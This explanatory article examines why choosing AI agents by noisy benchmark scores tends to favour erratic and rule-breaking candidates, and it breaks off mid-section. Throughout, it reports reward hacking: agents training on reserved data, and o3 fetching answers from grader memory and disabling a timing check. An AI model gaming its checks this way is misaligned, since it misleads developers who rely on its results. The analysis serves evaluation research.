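# Selecting AI Agents by Noisy Results: Why Risk-Takers and Rule-Breakers Win

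## What it means to select AI agents by their results

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it take actions, such as editing files or placing orders, over many steps. Developers usually build several versions of an agent. They might produce 100, with different instructions, settings or training, run them all on the same test tasks and ship the one with the highest score. This is selection on outcomes, which means keeping the candidates that scored best, whatever produced their scores. A candidate is anything that someone scores and then keeps or drops, such as an agent, a trained model, a single answer, an investment fund or a human trader.

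The top-ranked version may be the best of the 100, but it may also have scored highest through luck or by using a method the developer had forbidden.

Both problems appear in a real case from September 2026. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and asked them to improve it. They paired each of three agents with each of two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings, for 312 runs in all. They then scored every delivered program on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so guessing scores 0.5. The starting program scored 0.7148.

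Among runs that kept the rules, the average scores of the six pairings were within 0.0095 of each other. Scores within one typical pairing had a standard deviation (roughly, the usual distance from the average) of 0.0107, so a single run of each pairing is weak evidence of which is better. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules. Five trained on a labelled file that the rules reserved for checking, and five computed features from the batch of flights they had to predict. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study, so a developer who chose the top-scoring run would have chosen one that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe what the delivered code did and make no claim about intent.

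### Four places where AI developers keep the best

The simplest example is best-of-n, which means drawing n answers or runs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the quality the selector wants. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes drawing the n answers independently from the same model, and calls the score a proxy reward. This reward usually comes from a second model trained to estimate which answers people would prefer.

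Developers make a similar choice in training, when they save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains and keep one at the end. *Credit Where It Matters*, a 2026 paper on training agents for command-line work, follows the common practice of testing checkpoints at intervals on a set of validation tasks and keeping the one with the highest success rate, even if it isn't the last one. Developers can also repeat the whole training run from different random starting points and keep the best result.

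A leaderboard is a public ranking of models or agents by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Developers and users both select, since developers decide which versions to submit and users pick from near the top. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the standard practice in papers, model releases and community leaderboards is to run an agent once per task and report the fraction of tasks it solved.

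Evolutionary search selects candidates in repeated rounds, copying high scorers with changes while low scorers tend to drop out. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) lists the parts of such a system for writing code: a task with an automatic evaluator, a population or archive of programs, one or more language models that write altered versions, and a procedure that chooses which programs feed the next round. The candidates can also be agents. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), the system copies a parent agent, changes the copy's code, scores the child and stores it in an archive, from which it may later become a parent. In such searches, a candidate that scores well by luck can become the parent of later candidates.

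These practices differ widely in selection intensity, meaning how strict the choice is. For example, keeping one agent out of 100 is much stricter than keeping the better of two answers.

### What a score contains

A simple way to think about any of these scores is as a sum:

score = true quality + noise + exploit gain

True quality is the average result a candidate would get over unlimited tests on the task the selector cares about. Noise is the part of the score that would change if the candidate took the test again. The last part comes from an exploit, which raises the proxy score by breaking the intended rules of the task. Machine-learning researchers call the use of exploits reward hacking.

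Testing again can mean several things, and they do not have the same effect.

| Part of the score | Same questions again | New questions, same scoring | Scoring with the loophole closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Noise | Luck of the run changes, luck of the questions stays | Both change | Depends on whether the run and questions are new |
| Exploit gain | Stays if the candidate exploits every time | Usually stays | Disappears |

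Luck can move an agent's score by several percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding agents ten times each, at two settings, on 500 real software problems. Depending on the agent and setting, the best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero did not remove the variation. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small difference then grew into a different strategy. Much of this variation can come from borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that one agent setup, run five times on 32 test points, passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

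Luck in which questions are on the test is easier to miss, because rerunning the same test does not reveal it. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint of the same training run. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 percentage points on the half used to choose it, but by 0.05 on the other half. The models answered without random sampling, so retesting them on the first half would have produced about the same 1.33-point lead.

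That shortfall is an instance of the winner's curse, the tendency of the selected candidate's score to overstate its true quality. In decision-making, this is usually called the optimizer's curse. Khalaf and colleagues explain it with auctions, where each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the highest bid typically comes from an overestimate, so the winner overpays. The effect occurs even when all candidates are equally good. Suppose the scores of 100 equally good agents followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The top score would on average exceed the agents' shared true quality by about 3.8 points.

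Averaging over more tests reduces noise, and if the tests are independent, the noise's standard deviation falls with the square root of their number. But averaging may not reduce the effect of an exploit at all. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a task that asked OpenAI's o3 model for a fast program. The model's solution searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the step needed to time the work properly. On one research task, o3 eventually used an exploit in every run that METR generated. Averaging those runs would give a very stable score, but it would not measure what the task was meant to test.

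On a larger set of tasks, METR found exploits in only 0.7% of o3's runs. The gain from an exploit there would behave much like noise, since a rerun of the agent would probably lack it. It therefore matters whether a developer is selecting an agent or a program it produced. In the flight study, rerunning a delivered program that followed the rules reproduced its score to within about 0.0002 in the cases checked, whereas rerunning the agent produced a new program with a new score. Keeping the program preserves any exploit it contains, while keeping the agent preserves a tendency to exploit that may appear only rarely.

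The sum simplifies in two ways. First, exploit gain can include real predictive skill, as it may have for the five flight programs that broke the rules by training on the checking file, which gave them extra data from the same year as the hidden test flights. Second, a score can miss the goal without any luck or cheating, because the test measures something slightly different. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the whole gap between measure and goal as one random quantity. If the gap follows a bell curve, pushing the measure up weakens its link to the goal only slowly. But if the gap has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, very high scores can go together with worse results on the goal.

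### Two claims about who wins

One claim examined here is that selecting agents by their results favors high-variance candidates, whose results vary widely around their average because they take risks or are inconsistent. The other is that it favors candidates that use exploits. People often confuse the two, but the effects require different conditions and leave different evidence.

The variance claim is stronger than the claim that winners are lucky. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) models evolution in which each individual inherits a quality, and selection acts on that quality plus a random error that averages zero. All the errors come from the same distribution, so no individual is riskier than another. Even so, making selection stricter beyond a certain point slows the population's improvement, because selection keeps the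 luckiest rather than the fittest. For high-variance candidates to be over-represented at the top, candidates must also differ in how widely their results vary, which is the case the formal result on variance covers. If the variance claim holds, a winner should tend to do worse when retested, and its results should vary more across repeated tests than those of the candidates it beat.

The claim about exploits applies only when there is a loophole and at least one candidate uses it. The winning score can then hold up through any number of retests, until someone reads the code or repairs the scoring. The flight study directly supports this claim, although breaking the rules did not always help, and one of the ten offending programs scored below the starting code. Removing all ten lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695, but the spread between the pairings' averages barely changed, from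 0.0098 to 0.0095, so someone who compared only averages would hardly have noticed the problem.

Erratic behavior and cheating can occur separately, so evidence that selection favors one is not automatically evidence that it favors the other. An agent that cheats now and then shows both.

### Incentive and selection

Rule-breakers or risk-takers can come to fill the top places in two ways. Under an incentive, candidates know what earns a reward and change their behavior to get it. For example, a fund manager who expects the year's top fund to attract new money might make a larger bet. Under selection, candidates behave as they would have anyway, and the procedure keeps some and drops others, without anyone having to intend the result.

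In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built an experiment to isolate the effect of selection. Twenty agents, all using one language model and differing only in their written instructions, answered arithmetic questions for simulated money. Agents that went bankrupt left the market, and altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced them. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or had any memory. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for the length of the output, it fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. With random removals instead of bankruptcies, accuracy ended at 67%, so selection, not just the rewriting of instructions, explains the fall to 10%. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 1950 paper by Armen Alchian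 for the older economic idea that competition can shape behavior without the competitors being aware of it.

Incentives and selection need different remedies. A firm can weaken an incentive by hiding the ranking or paying for something else, but hiding the ranking doesn't weaken selection, because the candidates were never responding to the ranking.

Selection is harder to distinguish from incentives in current AI models, because training is itself a kind of selection that strengthens whatever behavior scored well. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes an early game-playing system whose boat circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. The system found this behavior more or less by accident, and training reinforced it. Rogero also reports that modern agents explicitly reason about fooling the grader. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores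 in METR's tests, and regards its cheating there as a habit that generalized from training. Past selection can therefore produce a model that acts as though it had an incentive.

### Why traders and funds are relevant

Investors were selecting by results long before AI agents existed. Investment returns are numerical and depend heavily on luck, and an analyst can measure their variability separately from their average. Researchers can also use fund records to follow winners for years after investors chose them. Copy trading, in which a customer's account automatically repeats a chosen trader's trades, is even more like picking an agent from a ranking.

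Such records are prone to survivorship bias, the error of studying only the candidates that were not dropped. A database that omits closed funds makes the surviving funds' methods look safer than they were. A developer who saves only the winning versions of an agent creates the same bias.

The analogy with fund managers is imperfect because people know they are being ranked, so a risky group at the top could reflect incentive, selection or both. People may also use exploits less often than models do. METR paid its human testers for high scores, yet it knows of only one case in which they cheated the way models did. It adds that the testers had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. Evidence from finance may therefore be a better guide to the variance claim than to the exploit claim.

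A developer can also copy an AI agent exactly, whereas someone who copies a trader gets the trades but not the judgement behind them. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models deployed copies as a population whose members all follow the same policy and, within a generation, face the same situation. Under those conditions, a thousand copies of a risk-taker do not spread risk as a thousand independent traders might.

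However, a developer can often repeat an agent's test at little cost, whereas nobody can rerun a fund's past decade. At list prices, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka put one run of their flight task at $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another on the same model, so 100 runs would cost roughly $8 or $186. They estimate that telling two of their agents apart on one model would take about 39 to 113 runs of each agent. Developers have less of this advantage when an agent trades in a live market, because each week of prices happens only once.

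## Why the top score often belongs to a high-variance candidate

A developer who keeps the top scorer can end up with a worse agent than if they had picked one at random. Suppose the developer tests 100 agents once each. Ninety are steady, and their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The other ten are risky, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. No agent uses an exploit and all the variation around each average is noise, so an agent's true quality is its average.

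An agent picked at random from this group has an expected true quality of 0.9, but the top scorer's is about 0.27, because one of the ten risky agents gets the top score about 73% of the time.

### The distribution of a maximum

The 73% follows from a simple fact about the highest of several independent scores. It is at or below some value v only if every one of the scores is. The chance of that, as Ben-Haim writes it in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019), is a product:

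G(v) = F₁(v) × F₂(v) × … × Fₙ(v)

Here Fᵢ(v) is the chance that candidate i scores v or less. Write Φ(z) for the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) is at most z. All 90 steady agents then score v or less with probability Φ(v − 1)⁹⁰, and all ten risky agents do so with probability Φ(v/3)¹⁰. A risky agent wins when the best risky score beats every steady score. Adding up the chance of this over all the values that the best risky score can take gives

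P(a risky agent wins) = ∫ Φ(v − 1)⁹⁰ d[Φ(v/3)¹⁰] ≈ 0.73

The winner therefore has a true quality of 0 about 73% of the time and 1 about 27% of the time, so its average true quality is 0.27.

Risky agents often win because first place in a field of 100 takes an extreme score, about 4.9 on average. A steady agent scores above 4 only 0.13% of the time, because 4 is three standard deviations above its average. A risky agent does so 9.1% of the time, because 4 is only one and a third standard deviations above its average. On average, the 90 steady agents together produce 0.12 scores above 4, while the ten risky agents produce 0.91.

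The result depends heavily on how many agents compete and how many times the developer tests each one. Throughout the table, one agent in ten is risky, agents are ranked by their average score over all tests, and luck is independent from test to test.

| Agents | Tests of each agent | Chance that a risky agent wins | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 21% | 0.79 |
| 30 | 1 | 41% | 0.59 |
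| 100 | 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 1 | over 99% | under 0.01 |
| 100 | 4 | 51% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 9 | 30% | 0.70 |
| 100 | 25 | 7% | 0.93 |

Adding candidates makes the winner worse. In a field of 1,000, the top scorer is almost certainly risky, even though 900 better agents took part. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model of competing firms by the organization theorist James March. If the firms' results follow bell curves, then as the number of competitors grows without bound, the top performer is likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its average.

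Repeated tests reduce the advantage of high variance by shrinking the spread of both groups' averages until the one-point difference in true quality dominates. After nine tests, risky agents still win three times as often as expected from their share of the field. After 25, they win less often than their share, and the top scorer is finally a better choice than a random pick.

### The winner's curse is a separate effect

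In the example with 100 agents and one test, the winning score overstates the winner's true quality by about 4.6 points on average. This is the winner's curse, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. It occurs even when no candidate is risky, as with the 100 equally good agents described earlier.

Ben-Haim gives a short proof. It assumes only that scores are unbiased, meaning that over many tests each candidate's scores would average out to its true quality. Let "the winner" be the candidate with the top score, and "the best" be the candidate with the highest true quality. Then

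winner's score − winner's quality ≥ winner's score − best's quality ≥ best's score − best's quality

The left-hand inequality holds because no candidate has a higher quality than the best, and the right-hand one because no candidate has a higher score than the winner. The final difference averages zero, so the winner's overstatement averages zero or more. The proof holds for any variances.

With three equally good candidates and equal bell-curve noise, the top score overstates its candidate's true quality by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. With ten candidates, the average is 1.54. True differences between candidates reduce the overstatement, but by less than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that paper's figures, which a simulation error had made too small. If three candidates are two standard deviations apart in true quality, the average overstatement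 is 0.21 standard deviations, not the 0.05 first printed. In that case the top scorer is the best candidate 92% of the time, though its score is still too high on average.

The winner's curse is also weaker when agents' errors are shared. Suppose two equally good agents can each score a fixed amount too high or too low, with equal chance. If their errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one scores too high. If they always err in the same direction, perhaps because the same test questions suit them both, the chance is 50% and the winner's score is right on average. A larger test also helps. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) finds that when several equally good models share one test set, the winner's overstatement per question shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of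 questions.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the "curse" is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. That is right when all the scores are equally noisy and the developer knows nothing else about the candidates. The top scorer is then still the best bet, but the developer should expect it to perform worse than its score.

Unequal noise can lead you to choose a worse option. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labeled as holding 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the commenter's draw, the highest label was 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have picked a box with 45 coins over the one with 50.

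In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal ran a larger version with 30 imaginary charities. The true effects all came from the same distribution, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for half of the charities. Over 10,000 runs, the charity with the highest estimate came from the noisy half 93% of the time. The higher estimate of the two halves' top charities belonged to the worse one about 70% of the time. Always taking the top charity from the well-measured half would have saved nearly twice as many lives. The noisy half's estimates carried less information, so picking the highest of them was less likely to find a good charity.

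If a risky agent is as good on average as its rivals, choosing it does not lower expected quality, but the developer gets a less predictable agent. This harm is different from the one in the example with 100 agents, where the risky candidates were worse on average.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting contests are a more realistic case, since less accurate forecasters also tend to have more variable results. Contestants state probabilities for future events, and the lowest total score wins. A contestant who says 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

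*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants forecasting 100 events, whose true probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probability by a fixed amount, up or down at random, and these amounts were evenly spaced from 0 for the most accurate contestant to 0.3 for the least accurate. In head-to-head comparisons, the more accurate contestant tended to win. For example, someone who missed by 0.10 beat someone who missed by 0.15 about 78% of the time. But the overall winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

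The best forecasters all give almost the true probabilities, so they get almost the same score, as if they were a single contestant. Contestants who miss by about 0.1 do slightly worse on average, but their scores differ from one another. There are so many of them that a few will, by luck, have missed mostly in the direction of what then happened, and those few can beat the best forecasters.

Aldous gives a simpler calculation in which every true probability is 0.5 and lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster always says 0.5, scores 0.25 on every question and totals 25 over 100 questions. A contestant who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random scores 0.16 or 0.36 on each question with equal chance, so their total averages 26 with a standard deviation of 1 (Aldous gives 0.98). This contestant has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. In a field of 300, Aldous expects a winning total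 of about 23, which the perfect forecaster can't reach because they always total 25.

Whether a high-variance candidate comes out on top depends largely on how lightly the score penalizes small errors. Because the score squares the error, missing by 0.1 worsens it by an average of only 0.01 per question but adds a good deal of variation. Aldous contrasts this with sport, where a mistake usually hurts the player and only rarely turns out to be lucky. An agent benchmark may be closer to sport, since a failed task earns nothing.

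The paradox also weakens under other assumptions. When Aldous made every contestant inaccurate, with errors from 0.15 to 0.45, the more accurate contestants were again more likely to win, although the most accurate won less often than intuition suggests. If all the contestants err in the same direction, for example by overestimating every probability, the most accurate has a comparatively large chance of winning. Real forecasters use much the same evidence, so they probably share many errors, and Aldous regards the assumption of independent errors as the model's more serious weakness.

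Results from real tournaments also suggest that the model overstates the role of luck. Aldous quotes a study in which the organizers moved each year's top performers into elite teams, and these "superforecasters" stayed accurate across hundreds of questions for two years in a row. Training and teamwork may explain part of their accuracy, but luck alone would not have kept them accurate for that long.

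### When the highest scores indicate less ability

A candidate with a very high score can have lower expected true quality than one with a fairly high score. Suppose we pick one of the 100 agents in the example at random and see its single score. If the score is 1, the agent's expected true quality is 0.97, because nearly all agents with that score are steady. The expected quality is 0.86 at a score of 3, 0.42 at 4, and 0.04 at 5, because beyond a certain point, a higher score is mainly evidence that the agent is risky.

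In 2012, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu made a similar argument about success. In their model, as Liu and Tsay describe it, a result depends on a person's merit and on how strongly early luck builds on itself, as when a popular song becomes more popular because people share it. The strength of this feedback varies more from case to case than merit does. An extreme success therefore probably comes from a case with strong feedback, where a little early luck could outweigh merit. People just below the top are less likely to have had such help, so they have the highest expected merit.

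Liu and Tsay illustrate the point with 8,297 music acts on the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single. This fits the model, although a chart position measures popularity rather than talent.

The same reversal can happen without any differences in risk. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each with a skill of either 1 or 0. A firm's performance was its skill plus a noise term drawn once, on entry, and kept for life. In each period, the worst-performing 10% left and new firms replaced them. When the noise followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When it followed a distribution with much more extreme values, the share rose at first, then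 fell, and ended close to its starting 50%. In that case, a firm that had survived 100 periods was less likely to be skilled than one that had survived 20.

Two conditions produce the decline, and one is that luck persists. Denrell and colleagues prove that if each firm draws new noise in every period, average skill among survivors keeps rising for any continuous noise distribution. In that case, a survivor must pass many separate tests, and the early, easier ones still provide some information about skill. When luck is permanent, longer survival only shows that the firm's single draw exceeded a higher threshold.

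The other condition is that the noise has a long tail. A value above some very large number is then almost certain to exceed that number plus one, so a one-point skill advantage hardly matters among extreme performers. Suppose half of all candidates have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0. With standard bell-curve noise, skilled candidates make up 76% of those who perform above 1 and 94% of those who perform above 3. With noise from the Cauchy distribution, the long-tailed one in the simulation, they make up 67% of those above 1 but only 53% of those above 10.

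Whether average skill rises or falls depends on the noise's hazard function, which is the density of the noise at a value divided by the chance of exceeding that value. Average skill keeps rising if this function keeps rising, as it does for the bell curve, and eventually falls if the function eventually falls, as it does for the log-normal and Cauchy distributions.

A developer creates this kind of persistent luck by testing each program once and reusing the score in every later round of a search. The long-tail condition is harder to meet. Trading profits seem more likely to meet it than pass rates, which can't exceed 100%, although Denrell and colleagues report that most of their results still hold when the noise has an upper limit.

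### Procedures that favor steady candidates

Some common procedures have the opposite bias. One is epsilon-greedy, a simple learning algorithm for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. It keeps a running average of each option's rewards. In most rounds it picks the option with the highest average, but with a small probability, epsilon, it picks at random.

A safe option that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays 1 or −1 with equal chance are equally good on average. Given this choice, the algorithm picks the safe option with a probability that approaches 1, as Haupt and Narayanan (2022) prove in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*.

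This happens because the algorithm corrects overestimates of the risky option much faster than underestimates. When the option's average is above 0, the algorithm keeps choosing it, and the new payoffs soon pull the average back toward the truth. When the average is below 0, the algorithm tries the option only in rare random rounds, so a low estimate can last a very long time. Over a long run, the estimate is below 0 most of the time.

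The proof requires epsilon to shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that the random trials never stop. It also requires a safe option with a fixed payoff that no other option beats on average, and risky options whose payoffs are symmetric around their average. In simulations that relaxed these conditions, the bias usually remained. When even the safest good option varied somewhat, the algorithm still favored it, though not completely.

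An option with a higher average eventually wins, but that can take a long time. In one simulation, the risky option had an average payoff of 0.1 and the safe option 0, yet the algorithm avoided the risky one for a long period. Haupt and Narayanan also show that changing how the algorithm estimates payoffs can remove the bias against risk. One such change, which makes the estimates unbiased, overcorrects and creates a preference for risk.

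Denrell and March described the same logic in people and organizations in 2001, as the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. People avoid whatever went badly the first time, so if the bad result was a fluke, they never find out. Likewise, a user who drops an agent after one poor session learns nothing more about it, while an agent that got lucky gets more work and soon shows its real level. Erratic agents are more likely to have a poor first session, so they lose more from this habit.

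Denrell and March also simulated firms that began with either a technology that gave a fixed return or one that started badly but improved with use. Denrell and colleagues recount that firms with the second technology tended to fail before it had improved enough, even when it was better in the long run. These firms failed because of a poor start, not variance, but in both cases selection happened before enough evidence had accumulated.

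Running out of money is harsher still, because the candidate can't recover even if its user would have been patient. Suppose an agent's wealth moves continuously, with average daily gain μ and daily standard deviation σ. If it starts with capital c, its chance of ever going broke is exp(−2μc/σ²). For an agent that starts with 10 and gains 1 a day on average, that chance is under 1% if the standard deviation is 2, but 57% if it is 6. A selector who kept the agents that were still solvent would end up mostly with the steadier kind, even though both kinds have the same average gain.

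Denrell and colleagues cite work in biology, dating back to the 1960s, showing that selection can work against the trait with the highest expected performance if that performance varies enough. They also cite models of firms in which a capacity to learn raises average performance in the long run but makes results more variable in the short run, so firms with this capacity may fail before they benefit from it.

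Compounding punishes variance even when nobody goes broke. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains this with a bettor who repeatedly stakes a fraction f of their money on a biased coin. If the coin comes up heads with probability p, a typical run of N bets multiplies the bettor's money by

(1 + f)^(Np) × (1 − f)^(N(1−p))

This is largest at f = 2p − 1, a rule called Kelly betting. With a 60% chance of heads, the best stake is 20% of one's money. After 100 bets with 60 wins, a bettor who followed the rule would have about 7.5 times the starting sum. A bettor who staked half their money each time would have about 3% of the starting sum, even though each of the larger bets had a higher expected profit.

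### What decides the direction

Which kind of candidate selection favors depends on how strict it is. In the example with 100 agents, a steady agent and a risky agent each have about a 31% chance of scoring above 1.5, so a developer who kept the top 31% of a large field would keep the two kinds in proportion to their numbers. Keeping fewer would favor the risky agents, and keeping more would favor the steady ones. A developer who dropped only the worst ten of the 100 would lose about four of the ten risky agents but only about six of the 90 steady ones. If both kinds were equally good on average, the dividing line would be the top 50%.

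A cap on scores also limits how far a high-variance agent can get ahead. On a benchmark where steady agents already solve 98% of the tasks, an erratic agent can beat them by at most two percentage points but can fall behind by many more. A profit ranking has no such cap, so risk-takers have more room to pull ahead.

The result also depends on which candidates the selector keeps testing. After one round, scores are as likely to be too high as too low, and the top-ranked candidates tend to be those whose scores are too high. If the selector then retests only the leaders, their overestimates shrink while the other candidates' underestimates remain, which makes epsilon-greedy cautious.

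Real procedures often combine these pressures, and the outcome depends on when the selector looks. Suppose 100 bettors follow the Kelly rule and 100 bolder ones stake half their money each time, each betting on a separate coin that wins 60% of the time. After 100 bets, most of the bold bettors are nearly broke, and a rule that dropped people as they fell behind would have removed mainly them. But roughly one bettor in 100 wins 72 or more bets. With 72 wins, a bold bettor has multiplied the starting sum nearly 18,000 times, against about 970 times for a Kelly bettor with the same number of wins. Someone who waited until the end and copied the richest of the 200 would usually copy a bold bettor.

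## Why selection also finds rule-breakers

A developer who samples enough attempts at a task can end up with a rule-breaker even if rule-breaking is rare. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of using an exploit, attempts are independent, and an exploit always outscores honest work. Best-of-n then picks an exploit unless all n attempts are honest, so

P(the winner used an exploit) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of using an exploit, and attempts that use one always beat those that don't, the winner will have used an exploit about 10% of the time with 10 attempts, 63% with 100 and over 99.9% with 1,000.

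The result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. An average rate of 1% could mean that the model exploits any task one time in 100. It could also mean that one task in 100 has a loophole the model uses every time, so an exploit wins on 1% of tasks whether one attempt is drawn or 100. METR's results suggest that real models fall somewhere in between, since o3's overall rate was low but it used an exploit in every run of one task. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit.

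### When honest work can compete

Exploits don't always win. Suppose an exploit earns a fixed score, and an honest attempt has a chance q of beating it. An exploit then wins if at least one attempt uses it and no honest attempt does better:

P(the winner used an exploit) = (1 − (1 − p)q)ⁿ − ((1 − p)(1 − q))ⁿ

With p and q both at 1%, this chance is 9% for 10 attempts and peaks at about 25% near 70 attempts. It is under 0.01% for 1,000 attempts, because that many attempts almost always include honest work that beats the exploit. Stricter selection keeps favoring exploits only if honest work can't match them.

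Many tests have a top mark, such as passing every check, that both honest and dishonest attempts can reach. If the developer picks at random among the perfect scores, the chance of picking an exploit is p / (p + (1 − p)q), where q is now the chance that an honest attempt gets full marks. With p at 1%, this chance is 2% on a task that honest attempts solve half the time, but 50% on one they solve 1% of the time. Exploits are most likely to be picked on the hardest tasks, where a developer has most reason to draw many attempts.

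A flawed grader can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute such ties to scoring that compresses many qualities into one number. They argue that strong training then pushes models toward the grader's blind spots, because high scores take less effort there.

### The chance of being caught

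If the developer inspects the attempts and throws out a share d of those that used an exploit, p becomes p(1 − d) in the simplest model. When inspection catches nine exploits in ten, the chance of ending up with an attempt that used an exploit falls from 63% to about 10% for 100 attempts, but returns to 63% if the developer runs ten times as many.

Once a penalty is large enough to keep a caught rule-breaker out of first place, increasing it can deter candidates from breaking the rules, but it doesn't help selection reject those that break them anyway. Suppose an exploit adds 5 points, enough to beat all honest work, and inspection catches 20% of exploits and deducts 100 points for each. Using the exploit then lowers a candidate's score by 15 points on average, so a candidate that weighed the odds would stay honest. But if 1% of candidates use it anyway, one that escaped inspection will have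 the top score in a field of 100 about 55% of the time. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would not change that figure, because the candidates that are caught have already lost. Catching a larger share of exploits would lower it.

*AI and Evolution* makes the same point about AI systems that people judge only by results. People will copy the most effective systems, even ones that use harmful or illegal methods, as long as nobody detects those methods.

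### Retesting can help the exploit

Repeated tests reduce the advantage of a lucky or erratic candidate, but they can increase the advantage of one that cheats, because averaging reduces the luck that lets honest agents finish ahead. Suppose 99 honest agents are equally good, and their scores on each test have a standard deviation of 1 point. Another agent is just as good but has an exploit worth 2 points on every test. The exploiting agent ranks first about 32% of the time after one test, 91% of the time when the developer averages four tests, and more than 99% of the time with nine.

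This agent's scores vary no more than other agents' scores. An exploit can even make results steadier, for example when a program looks up the correct answer in the scoring system's memory instead of calculating it. A developer who distrusts erratic agents and picks the most consistent high scorer may therefore choose the one with the most reliable exploit.

Exploits can also increase variance. An agent that cheats in one run out of ten and gains 10 points each time adds 1 point to its average, and the cheating alone gives its scores a standard deviation of 3 points. An exploit that inspectors sometimes catch also adds variance. So selecting for exploits also selects for variance only if the exploits work inconsistently.

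### Two forms of Goodhart's law

These examples illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Two of them, the regressional and extremal forms, require only a selector who keeps whatever scores above some threshold.

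The regressional form produces the winner's curse, because selecting for a high score also selects for random error. If quality and error follow bell curves with equal spread, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless, though, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone and describes this form as the easiest to beat. A selector who knows how large the errors tend to be can use Bayes' rule to discount the score.

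The extremal form is harder to correct, because the relation between score and goal is different at the extremes. Sometimes the selector has fitted a simple rule to ordinary cases, and the rule fails in extreme ones. At other times, the process that produces the scores changes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so anyone who learned in mild weather how its readings relate to wind damage will misjudge the damage from storms.

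Exploits can produce a change of this kind. In the flight-delay study, a higher score was some evidence of a better program, but only up to the score of the best honest run. Every score above that came from breaking a rule. A developer who had seen only honest runs would have had no data showing this.

The other two forms are causal and adversarial. The causal form arises when someone changes the measure itself, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching more. The adversarial form arises when other agents pursue their own goals in response to the measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) judged their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their findings might not hold for stronger models. METR's report on o3 suggests that models became capable of such strategies within about three years.

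### Heavy-tailed errors

How bad the highest-scoring candidates are depends on how the errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error, and study how the average V of candidates with U above a threshold t changes as t rises.

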